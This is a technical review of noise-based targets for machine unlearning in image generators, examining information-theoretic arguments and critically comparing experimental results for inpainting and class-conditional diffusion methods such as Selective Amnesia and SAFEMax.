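P_e ≥ (H(x | x̂) − 1) / log |𝒳|

H(x | x̂) is the uncertainty about x, in bits, that remains after seeing x̂, and |𝒳| is the number of possible inputs. Spartalis and colleagues argue that noise contains no semantic information about x, and that training the model to output noise therefore maximises the remaining uncertainty and raises the minimum error.

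But a class-conditional generator doesn't reconstruct a particular picture. CIFAR-10, the set of small images they use, has 5,000 training pictures of airplanes. Suppose x is one of them, chosen at random, and the original model generates a new airplane. Unless the model has memorised its training pictures, the new image gives no information about which one was chosen. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits, so Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 92% even though the model has forgotten nothing.

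Spartalis and colleagues try to connect the inequality to class erasure by counting x and x̂ as equal when they have the same semantic content, such as the same class. The uncertainty must then also be about classes. Suppose a user requests one of ten classes at random, and the model returns static for airplanes and correct pictures for everything else. Anyone who knows this and sees static can tell that the request was for an airplane, so H(x | x̂) is zero, as it was before unlearning.

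A substitute target gives a slightly higher H(x | x̂). If the model draws trucks in place of airplanes, a picture of a truck could come from either request. That leaves one bit of uncertainty in a fifth of cases, or 0.2 bits on average. In both examples Fano's inequality gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing, even though neither model draws an airplane when asked for one. A model can therefore forget a class completely without making H(x | x̂) large.

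The idea comes from *LoTUS* (2025), an earlier method by Spartalis and others for unlearning in classifiers. Its account of the information to remove assumes that the forget set contains only some of the examples in a class. Spartalis and colleagues later apply the idea to whole classes, where that assumption fails.

Fano's inequality fits photograph completion better, because the model receives part of a particular picture and tries to restore the rest. Even there, the output doesn't need high entropy. If the model produces the same plain grey patch for every forgotten photograph, its output has zero entropy but reveals no more about the missing part than static does. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) derives its guarantees by limiting the mutual information between the output under audit and the data or feature to be forgotten, which is a more relevant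 quantity than entropy.

### Deriving the target instead of choosing it

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, don't choose a target in advance. They look for the distribution p that stays closest to the original model's distribution q while keeping a required separation from the forgotten distribution q_u. The answer depends on how they measure closeness and separation. For one forgotten concept, their solutions are as follows, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

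| Minimise | While requiring | Optimal p is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| D(p‖q) | D(p‖q_u) ≥ b | q^(1/(1−λ)) / q_u^(λ/(1−λ)) |
| D(q‖p) | D(q_u‖p) ≥ b | q − λq_u |
| D(p‖q) | E_p[q_u(x)] ≤ ε | q · e^(−λq_u) |

The user sets the threshold b or ε, and the threshold determines λ. Requiring a minimum divergence makes the first two problems non-convex, which usually means that solving them with multipliers may miss the optimum. Khalafi and colleagues prove that it doesn't here.

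The second row is the easiest to follow. Suppose the original model draws ten non-overlapping classes equally often and should forget airplanes. Subtracting λq_u lowers the share of airplanes and leaves the other nine classes in their original proportions. A threshold of b = 6.9 reduces airplanes to about one picture in a thousand, with λ just under 0.1. If λ rises above 0.1, the difference becomes negative for airplanes and the objective has no minimum, which is the same failure as in gradient ascent.

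All three solutions reweight images the original model can already generate, and none adds a noise component. An image generator almost never produces pure noise, so noise would normally stay rare after the reweighting. The first solution equals q · (q/q_u)^(λ/(1−λ)), which could favour noise if noise were far less likely under the forgotten distribution than under the original model, but nothing in the problem requires that. As λ approaches 1, this solution concentrates on the images with the highest ratio of q to q_u, which may be a single image.

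Khalafi and colleagues tested the approach on Stable Diffusion. In one experiment, they removed horses from the pictures the model generates for "cowboy". At the same level of forgetting, the likelihood constraint in the third row kept the cowboy pictures closer to the original model's than a concept-erasing baseline did. On a toy mixture of three Gaussians, they found that the solution in the first row pushes the two retained groups away from the forgotten one, while the solution in the third row does not.

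In the cowboy experiment, q describes the model's response to a retained prompt, whereas noise targets are for prompts that ask for the horse itself. Both q and q_u are then the distribution of horse pictures, and the first problem becomes minimising D(p‖q) while keeping D(p‖q) at least b. Every distribution with a divergence of exactly b is an equally good solution. Noise is one of them for a suitable b, but so is a distribution of cow pictures with the same divergence. The second problem also has many equally good solutions. The third still has a single solution, but that solution only makes typical horses rarer and unusual ones more common.

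Distance alone therefore can't determine what a model should generate when someone asks for the forgotten content. The choice also depends on how well a real network can learn the target without disturbing its other outputs, which these formulas leave out. Khalafi and colleagues use the term "parametrization gap" for the difference between the ideal distribution and what the network can represent. They expect this gap to be large when the required separation is extreme or the forgotten and retained concepts are closely entangled.

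## How well does noise erase classes from models that complete pictures?

Distance from the forgotten data isn't enough to choose a target, so the case for noise depends on experiments. Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of noise as input to the frozen model. They tested this method on three kinds of picture-completing model and compared it with two simpler ways of using noise.

### The algorithm

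Li and colleagues update only the encoder. At each step they draw equal numbers of retained photographs x_r and forgotten photographs x_f, along with new Gaussian noise n, and adjust the encoder to lower

‖g_θ(v(x_r)) − g_0(v(x_r))‖ + α ‖g_θ(v(x_f)) − g_0(v(n))‖

The first term keeps the encoder's output for a retained photograph close to the frozen encoder's output. The second is the same forgetting loss as before, with a default weight α of 0.25. Leaving the decoder unchanged saves computation, but the decoder then keeps whatever it learned about the forgotten classes.

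The values in n are independent because the full covariance matrix was too large to store, and they have variance 1 because Li and colleagues rescale the photographs to that variance.

A weight below 1 favours the retained photographs more strongly than it would if the distances in the formula were squared. Suppose the encoder can't distinguish a retained photograph from a forgotten one, so it must give both the same vector. With squared distances, the best vector would be a fifth of the way from the frozen encoder's response to the average response to noise. With plain distances, it is exactly the frozen encoder's response, because the first term pulls towards that response with strength 1 however small the distance, while the second term pulls with strength 0.25 at most. So in theory, the encoder forgets only what it can distinguish from the retain set.

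In the diffusion version, the frozen encoder still receives the cropped original alongside the noise. It produces outputs at several stages, which Li and colleagues join into one long vector before measuring the distance.

### Results on three models

The diffusion model completes scenes from Places-365, a collection of photographs in 365 categories. Li and colleagues chose 50 categories at random to forget and 50 to retain, with 5,000 training pictures per category. For VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder (MAE), they used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and chose 100 to forget and 100 to retain, with 100 training pictures per class. Unlearning took about an hour on four graphics processors for VQ-GAN and MAE, and about an hour and a half on eight for the diffusion model.

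They tested each model on 5,000 new photographs from the forgotten classes and 5,000 from the retained ones, so the results show whether a model lost a whole class or only the pictures used in unlearning. The larger of their two crops removes a central square of 128 by 128 pixels, a quarter of a 256-by-256-pixel picture, and the smaller removes a sixteenth.

Besides FID, the reported measures are the inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes, and the CLIP similarity between the completed picture and the real one. On the forget set, a high FID and low values of the other two count as success.

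The four baselines are adapted from other tasks. Max Loss uses gradient ascent, Noisy Label puts the noise in the label, and Random Encoder pulls the encoder's output towards a raw Gaussian vector. Retain Label uses a substitute target, training the model to complete a forgotten photograph as if it were an unrelated retained one. The table gives FID for the larger crop.

| Method | Diffusion: retained | Diffusion: forgotten | VQ-GAN: retained | VQ-GAN: forgotten | MAE: retained | MAE: forgotten |
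|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 56.7 | 84.1 |
| Max Loss | 34.1 | 45.7 | 16.9 | 115.2 | 75.8 | 112.6 |
| Noisy Label | 14.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 79.5 | 60.4 | 136.5 |
| Retain Label | 23.1 | 104.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 72.8 | 145.3 |
| Random Encoder | 15.3 | 30.6 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 58.1 | 146.4 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 13.4 | 107.9 | 15.0 | 83.4 | 59.9 | 153.0 |
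| The same, with substitute retain data | 17.9 | 75.5 | 17.6 | 69.7 | 61.1 | 133.8 |

The diffusion model gave the best result. FID rose from 14.6 to 107.9 on the forgotten classes, but only from 12.2 to 13.4 on the retained ones. On the forgotten classes, the inception score also fell from 23.1 to 10.3 and the CLIP similarity from 0.89 to 0.69. With the smaller crop, FID on the forgotten classes rose only from 6.0 to 39.8, but this doesn't necessarily mean weaker forgetting, because most of each picture was never missing.

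VQ-GAN also completed pictures from its retained classes nearly as well as before. One set of examples includes two kinds of fish, and the model could no longer complete the one in the forget set but could still complete the one in the retain set.

The MAE results are less convincing. FID on forgotten classes nearly doubled, but CLIP similarity fell only from 0.71 to 0.67, and all four baselines scored between 0.65 and 0.67. The original MAE filled large holes poorly, which left less room for similarity to fall. But with the smaller crop, similarity started at 0.87 and the method lowered it only to 0.83, while every baseline lowered it at least as much.

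### How much of the gain comes from the target?

The cleanest comparison is with Random Encoder, which trains the same part of the model and treats retained photographs the same way, but has a different forgetting target. On the diffusion model, replacing Random Encoder's raw noise with the frozen encoder's output for noise raised FID on forgotten classes from 30.6 to 107.9. The same change added only about 11 points on VQ-GAN and 7 on MAE.

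The scatter of the raw noise may explain part of the large gap. With unsquared distances, the average pull towards the centre of the targets has a strength of roughly

d / √(d² + s²)

where d is the distance to the centre and s is the typical distance of the targets from it. For a Gaussian vector of m values, s is √m, and the joined outputs of the diffusion encoder form a very long vector. If the frozen encoder's responses to noise lie closer together, they pull harder. Random Encoder may then have needed more training or a larger α, and its low score would not show that raw noise is a bad target.

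On the diffusion model with the smaller crop, the two simpler noise methods damaged the retained classes about as much as the forgotten ones. Noisy Label raised FID by 12.5 points on the forgotten classes and 11.8 on the retained ones. Random Encoder raised it by 5.6 on the forgotten classes and 7.5 on the retained ones.

Retain Label matched the noise method's forgetting on the diffusion model, with an FID of 104.7 and the same CLIP similarity, but it damaged the retained classes more (an FID of 23.1 against 13.4). This is weak evidence that noise is better than substitutes in general, because Retain Label also updates the decoder as well as the encoder and doesn't use the frozen model to protect the retained classes. Its substitute, an unrelated photograph, also rarely fits the visible border.

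Gradient ascent did surprisingly well on VQ-GAN. It reached an FID of 115.2 on forgotten classes, against 83.4 for the noise method, and cut CLIP similarity further, while FID on retained classes was only 1.9 points higher. VQ-GAN's loss comes from a discriminator that keeps training, which may limit the damage. But gradient ascent did far worse on the diffusion model, and only Li and colleagues' noise method did reasonably well on all three models.

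FID on forgotten classes also has no target value, because Li and colleagues did not retrain a model without those classes for comparison. A retrained model could probably still continue grass, sky or a wall across the hole, and its FID might be far below 107.9. Whether noise is a good result depends on what the user wants. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which removes dog breeds from a generator that draws a requested class, notes that noise may be of little use to someone who wants a plausible picture without the forgotten features.

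### Retain data, weights and the type of noise

The original retained photographs may no longer be available when someone asks for a deletion, so Li and colleagues repeated the unlearning with substitutes from classes outside both the forget and retain sets. On the diffusion model, FID on forgotten classes reached only 75.5 instead of 107.9, and FID on retained classes rose to 17.9, though the researchers call the loss of performance slight. The losses on VQ-GAN and MAE were smaller. When they kept the real retain set but cut it from 100 pictures per class to as few as one, performance fell only a little.

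The substitute test also suggests what happens to classes that are neither forgotten nor rehearsed. The main ImageNet experiment has 800 such classes, and Li and colleagues report no scores for them. In the substitute run, the retained test classes also go unrehearsed, because the encoder trains on other classes instead. Their FID rose by 5.7 points on the diffusion model, 3.2 on VQ-GAN and 4.4 on MAE, compared with 1.2, 0.6 and 3.2 with the real retain data. The damage to other classes therefore seems modest, but the main results understate it.

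The weight α matters little above about 0.1. Li and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 1 on VQ-GAN and MAE, using 500 test pictures per set. FID is higher with so few pictures, so these scores can't be compared with those in the table. On VQ-GAN, FID on forgotten classes was 101.2 at α = 0.01, 179.5 at 0.1 and 184.6 at 1. On retained classes it stayed between 90.8 and 94.7. The retained scores may be this stable because the unsquared distances favour retained photographs whenever α is below 1.

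Li and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −1 and 1, again on VQ-GAN and MAE with 500 test pictures per set. Gaussian noise generally gave a higher FID and lower inception and CLIP scores on the forgotten classes. They present this as support for their lemma about Gaussian noise, but the lemma compares distributions with the same covariance. The uniform noise had a variance of one third and the Gaussian noise had a variance of 1, so the two differed in strength as well as shape. A fair test would use uniform noise between −√3 and √3, which has a variance of 1.

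### Does the noise contain traces of the photograph?

A filled-in region that looks like noise could still contain information about the missing content. Li and colleagues tested this on VQ-GAN. They had the unlearned model fill in the central square of each photograph, then kept only that square and had the original model generate the surroundings. If the square still held usable information about the photograph, the original model might be able to generate a similar picture around it.

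For forgotten classes, the second pictures had an FID of 156.68, compared with 28.96 when the original model had also done the first filling. Their inception score was 7.67 instead of 27.95, and their CLIP similarity to the real picture was 0.28 instead of 0.49. For retained classes, the FID was 36.74, compared with 36.14.

The check shows that the original VQ-GAN can't use the noisy filling to rebuild a forgotten scene. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that the noise is not correlated with the real forgotten pictures. But VQ-GAN was trained on natural photographs and would probably fail on any patch of static, even one with a faint pattern that identifies the photograph. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the forgotten class from the filling alone. It would also help to give the original model freshly drawn noise, to show whether it does any better with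 the unlearned model's fillings.

The check also doesn't measure the information left in the model's weights. It tests a single output for an ordinary input, and the original model may be unable to use that output even if the encoder or decoder still holds information about the forgotten classes.

### Adjusting how much the model forgets

Feng and colleagues, who presented their method at the ICLR conference in 2025, replace the fixed weight α with a limit on the forgetting loss. They still feed noise to the frozen model, but they compare complete output pictures instead of encoder vectors, and they train the decoder too. Write h_θ for the full model under training and h_0 for its frozen copy. The two losses are

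F(θ) = ‖h_θ(v(x_f)) − h_0(v(n))‖

R(θ) = ‖h_θ(v(x_r)) − h_0(v(x_r))‖

The method minimises the retention loss R while requiring F ≤ ε. A smaller ε means more thorough forgetting but leaves less room to protect the retain set.

Each update starts with the gradient of R and adds as much of the gradient of F as the limit requires:

step direction = ∇R + η∇F, where η = max((ψ − ∇R·∇F) / ‖∇F‖², 0)

The number ψ sets the minimum rate at which F must fall. If following ∇R alone would reduce F fast enough, η is zero and the update follows ∇R. If the two goals conflict, η grows until F falls at the required rate, whereas a fixed α would not adjust.

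The method first finds the two ends of the range, the most forgetting and the least. For the most forgetting, it sets ψ proportional to ‖∇F‖², so F keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. Swapping the roles of F and R gives the other end. The engineer then picks an ε between the two, and the method sets ψ proportional to F − ε. ψ is positive while the model has forgotten too little and negative once F is below ε, which allows F to rise again if that helps the retain set.

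Feng and colleagues prove that the solutions are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither loss can be reduced without increasing the other. But the proof assumes that both losses are convex near the solution, which is generally not true for neural networks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker without convexity.

Tests of the method used the same three kinds of model, with a central crop reported as 50%. The table shows FID at five settings. Each percentage is how far ε has moved from the end with the most forgetting.

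| Setting | MAE: forgotten | MAE: retained | VQ-GAN: forgotten | VQ-GAN: retained | Diffusion: forgotten | Diffusion: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3 | 14.9 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| Most forgetting | 154.6 | 68.5 | 139.2 | 26.4 | 165.1 | 95.4 |
| 25% | 85.4 | 59.1 | 130.7 | 24.6 | 138.0 | 84.2 |
| 50% | 57.8 | 51.0 | 123.3 | 22.7 | 118.8 | 71.4 |
| 75% | 42.5 | 31.8 | 116.6 | 20.6 | 104.2 | 63.6 |
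| Least forgetting | 31.3 | 25.8 | 109.3 | 20.3 | 90.0 | 53.0 |

Both scores fall steadily as ε rises, so the control works, but its effect varies by model. On MAE, raising ε through the first quarter of its range halves the forgetting, while the retained classes recover only slightly. On VQ-GAN, most of the forgetting remains even at the setting where it is weakest.

The results at the end with the least forgetting also differ from what the theory predicts. The original model has a retention loss of exactly zero, so a solution at this end should complete the retained training photographs as before. But MAE's FID on retained classes rose from 14.9 to 25.8. Either training stopped before reaching this end, or matching the frozen model on training photographs did not carry over to new ones. The diffusion model's completions of retained classes were closer to real pictures after unlearning than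 before, even though it was trained to match the frozen model's output on those classes, so its scores are hard to read as a measure of damage.

At the setting with the most forgetting, the new method beat Li and colleagues' method, as run by Feng and colleagues, on all three models. The gain was largest on VQ-GAN, where FID was higher on forgotten classes (139.2 against 103.2) and lower on retained ones (26.4 against 37.9). On MAE, FID was 154.6 against 149.8 on forgotten classes and 68.5 against 74.1 on retained ones. The new method also worked better without real retain data. With only substitute data, the diffusion model's FID was 168.4 on forgotten classes and 96.6 on retained ones, almost the same as with real data.

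The comparison between the two methods may not be fair. Feng and colleagues describe the earlier method as Noisy Label plus a weighted loss on the retain set, but this description omits the frozen encoder's response to noise. In their run, the earlier method raised FID on MAE's retained classes from 14.9 to 74.1. Li and colleagues had reported a rise of about three points, although from a much worse starting score.

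The baselines' results changed even more between the two papers. On VQ-GAN, Li and colleagues found that gradient ascent forgot well and Retain Label hardly forgot at all, while Feng and colleagues found the reverse. On the diffusion model, Retain Label went from nearly the best forgetting to almost none. Differences in crops and test sets seem unlikely to explain reversals this large, so the results probably depend heavily on training settings. A lead of a few FID points over a baseline in either paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

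Feng and colleagues also considered training the model to fill the hole with plausible background instead of noise. They argue that this is superficial unlearning that only confuses what the model knows, and that noise has a stronger effect in their experience. They give no measurements for this comparison. They also seem to count an effect as stronger when the result is further from the original picture, a criterion that inherently favours noise.

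### An independent test

Xuan and Li (2025) tested Li and colleagues' method separately in *RUB*, a benchmark of how well unlearning withstands attempts to undo it. (This Li is Xingyu Li, who was not part of the earlier study.) Their test used MAE and the earlier study's list of 200 ImageNet classes, again with 100 to forget and 100 to retain.

FID rose from 103.38 to 306.43 on forgotten classes, but only from 96.12 to 100.15 on retained classes. The inception score fell from 6.39 to 2.79 on forgotten classes and barely changed on retained ones. These scores are on a different scale from those of the earlier study, but they confirm its main result that the method can badly degrade how a model completes pictures from chosen classes while barely affecting the classes it rehearses.

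Xuan and Li also ran a version of SalUn on the same task. It raised FID on forgotten classes slightly further, to 330.79, but damaged the retained classes more, raising their FID to 130.45. When Xuan and Li deliberately altered the inputs, however, both models could again complete forgotten photographs well.

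## How well does noise erase a class from a class-conditional diffusion model?

A class-conditional generator produces images of whichever class the user names, so erasing a class means changing what the model generates for that class. Selective Amnesia, by Heng and Soh, does this by using noise as the training image, while SAFEMax, by Spartalis and colleagues, uses noise as the training label. On small images, both methods make the model generate static in place of the forgotten class. Their effect on the other classes is harder to judge, and the classifiers used to measure forgetting give odd results on images of noise.

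### Selective Amnesia

Heng and Soh built their method from two techniques in continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. The engineer needs the trained model but not its training data, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Have the original model generate a stock of pictures. Heng and Soh used 5,000 for each diffusion model.
2. Use these pictures to estimate how strongly each weight affects what the model already does.
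3. Train on pictures of uniform noise that carry the forgotten label, and on stored pictures of the other classes with their correct labels. Rehearsing the model's own samples is called generative replay.
4. During this training, penalise changes to the weights that matter most.

For a diffusion model, the training loss is

E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t n + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, c_f, t)‖² + E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x̃_r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, c_r, t)‖² + λ Σ_i (F_i/2)(θ_i − θ_i*)²

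Here x̃_r is a stored picture, θ_i* is the original value of weight i, and F_i is that weight's Fisher information, the measure of importance from step 2. The engineer computes F_i by taking the derivative of the model's log-likelihood bound with respect to the weight, squaring it, and averaging over the stored pictures. This is slow for diffusion models because the bound is a sum over all the diffusion steps.

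Heng and Soh erased the digit 0 from a small model that generates handwritten digits (MNIST). They also erased airplanes from two diffusion models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on STL-10 pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They ran a classifier on 500 pictures generated for the forgotten class. In the table, precision is the share of generated pictures within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures within the range of generated ones.

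| Model | Retained FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of forgotten class | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | – | – | – | 0.967 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, λ = 100 | – | – | – | 0.058 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, trained without airplanes | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.98 |
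| CIFAR-10, λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 50 | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 10, no replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 | 0.89 |
| STL-10, original | 14.5 | 0.356 | 0.796 | 0.987 | 0.04 |
| STL-10, λ = 10 | 18.0 | 0.378 | 0.713 | 0.019 | 1.80 |

With λ = 10 on CIFAR-10, the average probability of an airplane fell from 0.979 to 0.156, and FID on the other nine classes improved slightly. However, precision rose and recall fell, which indicates a loss of variety. Heng and Soh suspect slight overfitting. Training ran for 20,000 steps with batches of 128, so the model was trained on each stored picture hundreds of times. Guidance during sampling may also have contributed, because it makes samples less varied.

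The damage was clearer on STL-10, where FID on the retained classes rose from 14.5 to 18.0 and recall fell by about a tenth. Heng and Soh attribute this to the small number of replayed images but did not test a larger number.

Without replay, FID rose to 126, so the weight penalty alone can't protect the other classes. The penalty still helps, since FID was twice as high at λ = 1 as at λ = 10.

The forgetting scores at λ = 1 and without replay are strange, because both changes should make forgetting easier. A weaker penalty gives the model more freedom to learn the noise, and removing replay takes away a competing goal. Yet in both cases the classifier gave airplanes an average probability of 0.70 or more, which looks like a failure to forget.

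A likely explanation is that the classifier mistook noise for airplanes. Heng and Soh remark that samples at λ = 1 and λ = 10 are hard to tell apart by eye, and at λ = 10 the airplanes had become noise. The averages also support this explanation. The original model's airplanes had a probability of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.03. At λ = 1, the average probability was 0.70 and the average entropy was 0.98, so no more than about half of the pictures can have been as clear to the classifier as the original airplanes. The same limit holds for the run without replay. Some of the pictures may still have been airplanes, but the score alone can't show how many.

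### SAFEMax

In SAFEMax, Spartalis and colleagues drop the Fisher information and combine the noise-label loss with ordinary training on the retained classes. The weighting exp(−λt/T), where λ is now a decay rate, concentrates the forgetting on lightly noised images. These still show details of the class, while heavily noised images look much alike across all classes.

The experiments used SAFEMax, Selective Amnesia and SalUn to erase each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a separate run. SalUn uses another class as a substitute target. SAFEMax and SalUn ran for 1,000 steps, and Selective Amnesia ran for its original 20,000. The table gives averages over the ten classes and has a separate row for unlearning accuracy on birds.

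| Measure | Selective Amnesia | SalUn | SAFEMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID on retained classes | 17.71 | 16.76 | 16.74 |
| Unlearning accuracy, nine classes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Unlearning accuracy, birds | 1.8% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Classifier entropy | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Running time, minutes | 174.4 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| Peak memory, GB | 17.3 | 23.2 | 9.5 |

SAFEMax and SalUn are tied on image quality. Their mean FIDs differ by 0.02, and SalUn has the lower FID in six of the ten classes. SAFEMax has a lower FID than Selective Amnesia in every class, by about one point on average. SAFEMax was no more consistent across classes than the other two methods. The ten FIDs that Spartalis and colleagues list for it have a standard deviation of 1.48, although they report 0.32 for SAFEMax and about 1.3 for the other two.

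The comparison doesn't include the original model or one retrained without the forgotten class, so it ranks the three methods without showing how much damage any of them did. An FID of 16.74 could mean serious damage or very little, depending on the original model's FID.

SAFEMax ran about 30 times faster than Selective Amnesia, mostly because it used fewer steps. Selective Amnesia took 20 times as many steps, and each step took about one and a half times as long. Spartalis and colleagues did not try Selective Amnesia with fewer steps, so its minimum running time is unknown.

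The table leaves out the 1,227 minutes that Selective Amnesia also needed to compute the Fisher information. With that time included, SAFEMax was more than 230 times faster. However, the Fisher information depends on the original model and averages over all its classes, so an engineer could compute it once and reuse it for several requests to erase any of the ten classes from that model.

Selective Amnesia needs no original data because it rehearses generated pictures, a practical advantage that the table doesn't show. SAFEMax, as Spartalis and colleagues describe it, trains on pictures of both the forgotten and the retained classes. An engineer could presumably generate those pictures too, but the published test doesn't show how well that would work.

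### Noise that the classifier calls birds

SAFEMax's unlearning accuracy was 100% for nine classes and 0% for birds. Spartalis and colleagues inspected the images and found that the bird model generated noise like the others. It scored 0% because the classifier labelled that noise as birds. The classifier did the same with Selective Amnesia's noise, which gave that method an unlearning accuracy of 1.8% for birds.

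The classifier had to assign every image to one of ten classes. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 taught it to distinguish those classes but didn't determine which one it should choose for noise. Heng and Soh prepared their classifier the same way, and in some runs it may have labeled noise most often as airplanes. The most common label can evidently vary with the classifier or the exact kind of noise.

The nine perfect scores also depend on how the classifier labels noise. If it labels all such noise as birds, a model that has forgotten airplanes scores 100% and a model that has forgotten birds scores 0%, even when the two generate identical static. A score of 100% for airplanes shows only that the classifier labeled no image as an airplane, so a model that drew clear pictures of birds instead would score just as well. Averaging over all ten classes would understate how well SAFEMax and Selective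 Amnesia forget. Each would score 90%, behind SalUn at 99.5%, solely because of the bird class.

Classifier entropy doesn't solve the problem. Heng and Soh expected noise to bring it close to the maximum of 2.30, but SAFEMax reached only half of that, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely classes. A classifier can be fairly confident about a picture that contains no information, as the birds show, so the result doesn't mean that half of the class information survived.

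Neither paper reports the classifier's entropy on real noise, which is needed as a reference. If real noise also scored about 1.14, SAFEMax's outputs would already score as high as noise can on this classifier. Entropy ranged only from 1.118 to 1.156 across the ten erased classes, which is consistent with all ten models producing the same kind of noise.

Selective Amnesia's lower entropy of 0.97 could likewise reflect a different kind of noise rather than weaker forgetting. Spartalis and colleagues note that Gaussian noise with variance 1 has a higher entropy per value (1.42) than uniform noise between −1 and 1 (0.69). But those figures describe the noise used in training, while the 0.97 is the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the generated images, whose values are limited to the pixel range.

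Researchers could easily improve the test by adding an eleventh class, made up of noise images, to the classifier's training data, or by reporting the classifier's predictions on real noise next to its predictions on the model's output. On their conference poster, Spartalis and colleagues list a different way of evaluating unlearning accuracy as future work.

### What SAFEMax's noise label is

The static in SAFEMax's samples shows that the noise in the label can't be the same noise that was added to the input, since that loss would have erased nothing. The label could still be either a separate draw or the accumulated noise at the end of the diffusion process, because both should produce static.

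The code for SAFEMax would answer the question, but Spartalis and colleagues offer only the paper and the poster on their project page, where they call the experiments preliminary. The code they released with *LoTUS* is for classifiers. Anyone who reimplements SAFEMax has to choose an interpretation of the method, and should probably draw the label's noise separately.

The effect of the weighting is also uncertain. In the airplane test, the only class compared, a decay rate of 1 gave a slightly better FID on the retained classes than equal weights did (13.11 versus 13.89), and unlearning accuracy was 100% in both cases. Raising the decay rate to 50 and 100 lowered unlearning accuracy to 98.8% and 83.8%, respectively.

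Those last figures are surprisingly high. With a decay rate of 100 and the usual 1,000 diffusion steps, the weight falls below 1% after step 46. At that step the noise in the mixture has a standard deviation of only about 0.16, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, so the training to forget acts almost entirely on pictures that are nearly clean. If the network's predictions at the noisier steps stayed close to the original ones, the sampler would draw an airplane and then fail to remove the last of the grain. If the classifier didn't recognise the grainy airplane, unlearning accuracy would count it as forgotten, just as it would an image with no airplane. This is only a possibility, because the same network weights serve every step and the training may have changed the predictions at the noisier steps too.

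### Tests by other researchers

Several 2026 papers include Selective Amnesia in their comparisons, and most of them find more damage to the retained classes than Heng and Soh did. Three of them, *Designing to Forget*, *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* and *PECKER*, do not compare SAFEMax.

*Designing to Forget* has the most informative test, because it includes models retrained without the forgotten class. It covers five CIFAR-10 classes:

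| Forgotten class | Selective Amnesia: unlearning accuracy | Selective Amnesia: retained FID | SalUn: retained FID | Retrained model: retained FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 100% | 23.56 | 21.23 | 11.21 |
| Cat | 85.8% | 21.34 | 20.29 | 10.84 |
| Dog | 91.4% | 21.19 | 20.18 | 10.88 |
| Horse | 100% | 21.13 | 20.70 | 10.00 |
| Truck | 100% | 29.04 | 20.45 | 10.15 |

Selective Amnesia roughly doubled FID compared with retraining, and nearly tripled it for trucks. SalUn's FID was almost as far from that of the retrained models on four of the five classes, so the noise target can't be the only cause of the gap. Accuracy may have been lower for cats and dogs because the model still generated some recognisable animals, or because the classifier labelled some of the static as cats and dogs.

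Heng and Soh's CIFAR-10 experiment erased only airplanes, which may be a favourable choice. In the ten-class comparison by Spartalis and colleagues, all three methods had their lowest FID on the retained classes when erasing airplanes. For Selective Amnesia, that FID was 14.29, compared with 17.31 to 18.72 when erasing any of the other nine classes. Heng and Soh reported a much lower FID of 9.08 for the same airplane task.

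*Designing to Forget* also proposes using FID to compare images from the unlearned and retrained models across all ten classes. Selective Amnesia scored between 31 and 36 on four classes and an unexplained 478 on horses, while SalUn scored between 3.6 and 6.9. This measure penalises noise by design, whereas classifier entropy rewards it. It is more useful to someone who wants to imitate retraining than to someone who would accept noise as a refusal to generate the erased class.

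*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* reports the same figures for Selective Amnesia as *Designing to Forget*, to the last decimal, so the two papers aren't separate replications. The newer paper also introduces a method that keeps the strongest components of each weight update and discards the weak ones. Applied to SalUn with the same substitute target, it lowered FID on the retained classes from between 20 and 21 to between 15 and 16. That improvement is much larger than any difference between noise and substitute targets in the comparison by Spartalis and colleagues. The update method can evidently matter more than the choice between the two targets, and a noise target might benefit from the same treatment.

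*PECKER* reports better results for Selective Amnesia, with 100% unlearning accuracy on airplanes and a retained FID of 13.80 on CIFAR-10 and 14.42 on STL-10. The STL-10 figure is lower than the 19.49 for the paper's own method. But the same table gives models retrained without airplanes an FID of 303 on CIFAR-10 and 274 on STL-10. Retrained models should be among the best on the retained classes, so something probably went wrong in that part of the test, and the other figures deserve some caution.

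Newer methods do less damage on this task. *BARRIER* (2026) reports 99.64% unlearning accuracy on airplanes and an FID of 5.35 for Score Forgetting Distillation, which redirects the forgotten label to another class. *PECKER* reports a similar FID of 5.71 for the same method, but an accuracy of only 93.72%. Starting models and training settings differ between papers. SalUn's FID on airplanes, for example, is 11.21 in *BARRIER* and 14.11 in the comparison by Spartalis and colleagues. A gap of two or three points between papers therefore means little, but the gap between about 5 and the 13 or more reported for noise in later tests is harder to explain by differences in setup.

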